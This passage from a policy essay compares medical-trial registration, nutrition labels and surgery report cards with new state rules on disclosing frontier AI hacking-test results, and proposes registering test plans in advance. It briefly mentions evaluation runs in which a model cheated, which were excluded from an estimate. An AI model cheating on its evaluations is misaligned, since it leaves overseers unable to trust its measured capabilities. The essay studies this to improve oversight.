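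Supporters see the state laws as a substitute for a national one. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and Dougherty (2026) cites lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. Developers are unlikely to write a separate system card for each state, so readers elsewhere will probably benefit too. A single federal law would be simpler for companies, but it could replace the state laws with something weaker.

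Companies also worry that reports will expose trade secrets or help attackers. The laws let developers redact what they publish and require officials to limit who sees the reports on internal use. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers added rules on proprietary information and auditors' qualifications after Anthropic and others raised concerns. Some risk remains because a state agency that holds confidential reports on the most dangerous models is an attractive target for hackers.

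Because of this secrecy, the public depends on what officials choose to summarize. New York gives its officials the most freedom. From January 2028, its office must publish a yearly report, which can include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, except trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The office could report how many developers had sent it unpublished hacking results.

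## Has mandatory reporting reduced selective disclosure in other industries?

The laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on what companies hide. Medicine, food and hospitals have had reporting duties for much longer. In several cases researchers have studied, these duties increased disclosure of unfavourable results. But a duty to report clinical trials worked poorly when nobody enforced it, and publishing death rates led some hospitals to operate on healthier patients.

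### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US must register the trials for its application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and state in advance how it will analyse the data. After the trials, it submits the results of that analysis and the raw data. For a long time, companies did not have to publish the results, so the FDA knew about failed trials that never appeared in a medical journal.

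*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the results published in journals. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's judgment | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
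| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials seemed to have positive results, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The journals also made the drugs look about a third more effective, with an average advantage over a placebo of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's files.

Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had disappointing results. A doctor who knew that a trial had taken place but couldn't find an article about it would nearly always have been right to assume that its results were disappointing. But someone reading only the journals wouldn't have known that most of these trials existed. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had withheld the results or journals had rejected them.

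Selective disclosure was harder to detect in the 11 trials in the fourth column because each had a published article. In each trial, the company's registered main outcome showed no clear benefit, and the article highlighted a different measure that did. Nine of the articles left out the original result. A later analysis of 105 trials, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, points out that nobody could have established this without the FDA's files.

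### Did public registration help?

The US opened a public register of clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004 an international group of journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and in 2007 Congress required registration for many trials.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers nearly always publish trials this large, so unpublished failures probably explain little of the drop.

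Kaplan and Irvin's preferred explanation is that researchers could no longer choose their main outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other measure of heart health improved significantly. If the researchers could have made that measure their main outcome, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

This is suggestive, but we can't separate the effect of registration from the effect of time, because researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Perhaps the most effective heart drugs were easier to find and came first. Researchers also registered many of these trials late. According to the paper's list, 18 of the 25 had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov existed, so their researchers could have registered them before seeing the results, but not before designing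 the trial.

The antidepressant evidence is more direct because it includes the regulator's verdict on each trial. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2008 comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies openly published 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations.

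Eight of the 15 negative trials had a public registry number, and companies openly published six of those. They openly published only one of the seven without a number. The sample is tiny, though, and five of those seven trials concerned the same drug, so the difference may reflect one or two companies' habits rather than registration. Lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants could also have improved reporting without any new rules, as the 2022 paper acknowledges.

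### A deadline that nobody enforced

The 2007 law also requires sponsors, the organizations responsible for trials, to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last patient's final measurement for the main outcome. It was unclear exactly which trials this covered until a clarifying rule took effect in 2017. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked every trial they could identify whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of 4,209 trials (41%), or 64% including late reports. Drug and device companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest compliance, with 31% reported on time.

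These figures probably overstate how much was secret, because DeVito and colleagues counted only results on the register. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials, some of which the law may not have covered. Only 46% had results on the register, but 81% had results somewhere within five years, often in a journal article. Doctors could eventually find the results published elsewhere, but those results were not guaranteed to follow a standard form.

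The FDA could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with overdue results. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019, but they couldn't find any fines. The FDA had told them it preferred voluntary compliance.

In March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials (Gottfried, 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*). The campaign group TranspariMED believes that most of the institutions had never heard from the FDA about their duty to report results. By the FDA's count, 29.6% of the trials covered still had no results on the register (BioSpace, *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*). That looks slightly better than the 36% missing in 2019, but the two counts used different methods, and sponsors of older trials have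 had years longer to report. The FDA last sent formal noncompliance letters in October, to two companies (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

### Salad dressing, restaurants and heart surgery

Mandatory labels have changed what shoppers buy. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used supermarket sales data from before and after the US required nutrition labels on most food. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat salad dressing had one and most of the fattier dressings didn't, which partly fits the theory of voluntary disclosure. But the unlabelled dressings still varied a lot in fat content, and shoppers couldn't tell which were the fattiest. Once labels became compulsory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly, so some shoppers evidently hadn't assumed that unlabelled dressings were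 among the fattiest.

The evidence from restaurants is less settled. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade of A, B or C to display at the entrance. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) challenged the finding on hospital admissions. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and when it ended, admissions fell similarly in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but the evidence that they prevented illness is now weak.

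Report cards on heart surgery show how disclosure can backfire. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication began. Surgery shifted towards healthier patients, and sicker patients ended up with worse health and higher costs. The published rates accounted for how ill the patients were, but surgeons often know more about a patient's chances than a statistical adjustment can capture, so they can lower their death rates by declining the riskiest cases.

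An AI developer has even more control over its results than a surgeon does. If the law rewarded low hacking scores, some developers would probably get them by using weaker elicitation. In Los Angeles, outside inspectors check restaurant kitchens. Letting outsiders choose at least some of the tasks and budgets would give hacking scores similar protection.

### Registering a hacking test in advance

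Registration before the result is known seems the most useful of these features for hacking tests. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests, each with a 40% chance of giving a reassuring result. The developer has a 92% chance of having a reassuring result to headline if it picks the headline test afterwards, but a 40% chance if it has to name that test beforehand.

OpenAI already sets the warning score for its automated tests in advance, but outsiders can't see when it set the score or whether it later changed it. With public registration, a developer would file a dated test plan with an independent body before testing a model. It would then publish a result for each item in the plan or explain why there is none. Medicine's forms are a guide to what the plan and the results should contain.

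| On the clinical trial register | Equivalent for a hacking test |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | The headline test and its success rule |
| Planned number of patients | The number of attempts and the token budget |
| Patients' characteristics at the start | The checkpoint, its tools and its safeguards |
| How many patients began, dropped out and finished | How many runs began, how many the testers excluded, and why |
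| Harmful side effects | Actions outside the limits of the test |

The fourth row would have helped readers of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, where the choice to exclude runs with cheating changed the estimate severalfold. METR explained this choice in its report, but a developer might not explain a similar one.

This kind of form doesn't require everyone to run the same test, which matters because hacking has no agreed unit of measurement, whereas fat is measured in grams. Gottfried notes that the American rules on reporting trials don't dictate how researchers design the trials. A form couldn't make two hacking scores comparable, but it would make it easier to see whether they are.

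The main weakness of registration is that a developer could run a test privately and register it only after seeing the result. This is much harder to do with a clinical trial, which needs patients, doctors and often years of work, than with a hacking test that may take a few hours. One answer is a standing plan that covers every model a company releases, with changes applying only to models it hasn't started to train. An auditor could also check the company's computing records against the plan for unregistered tests.

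Registration needn't stop testers from following up surprises. They would object if it did, since some of the most important findings come from experts improvising. Medical researchers may report unplanned analyses as long as they label them as such, and developers could do the same. If a developer worries that a detailed public plan would reveal the tasks and cause contamination, it could file the details privately and publish only the name of each test, its budget and its success rule.

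Registration would also make it possible to count missing hacking results. Nobody can do this now because system cards don't list tests whose results are missing. DeVito and colleagues could calculate a percentage for trials because the register includes those without results.

### Fast releases, dangerous details and enforcement

A drug stays the same for decades, so a result that arrives a year late is still useful. OpenAI rated one model Critical for hacking in September 2026 and another in November. With a one-year deadline, the first model's result could arrive after customers had moved on to a newer model. For AI, results have to be due at release, and a new checkpoint needs either a new result or an explanation of why the old one still applies.

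Medicine also lets sponsors postpone publication openly. A sponsor can get a certificate of delay, for example while a product is still waiting for approval, and DeVito and colleagues found 666 overdue trials that had one. A developer with a dangerous result could apply for something similar, with an expiry date that depends on when software makers fix the flaws. The public would then know that the result existed and when to expect it.

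An official body would have to hold the full result in the meantime. Outsiders were able to catch the switched outcomes in antidepressant trials because of the FDA's files, but for the eight older drugs the researchers had to rely on copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. California's secrecy rules for AI incident reports would block such requests. Regulators can also publish their own documents with sensitive parts removed, and a company is less likely to misdescribe a decision that anyone can read. In July 2025 the FDA began releasing its letters rejecting new drugs, and analysts told BioSpace that companies had since become more open about why the agency had rejected their drugs.

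Enforcement may be easier for AI than for medicine. The FDA has to track thousands of sponsors, many of them small, and DeVito and colleagues found that small sponsors were by far the least likely to report. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a few officials could check every release by hand. They might not need large fines. Clinical trial registrations rose 73% in five months in 2005, after the journal editors announced their rule, because researchers who ignored it risked being unable to publish.

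But better reporting might do less to make AI products safer than it did to change sales of salad dressing. *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, by the US Department of Agriculture economists Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff, concludes that compulsory labels are usually better at informing buyers than at reducing harm to other people. A fatty dressing harms the person who eats it, while most victims of AI-assisted hacking are not the model's customers. A complete set of hacking results would still help defenders and officials, but buyers might put little pressure on developers to make their models less dangerous.
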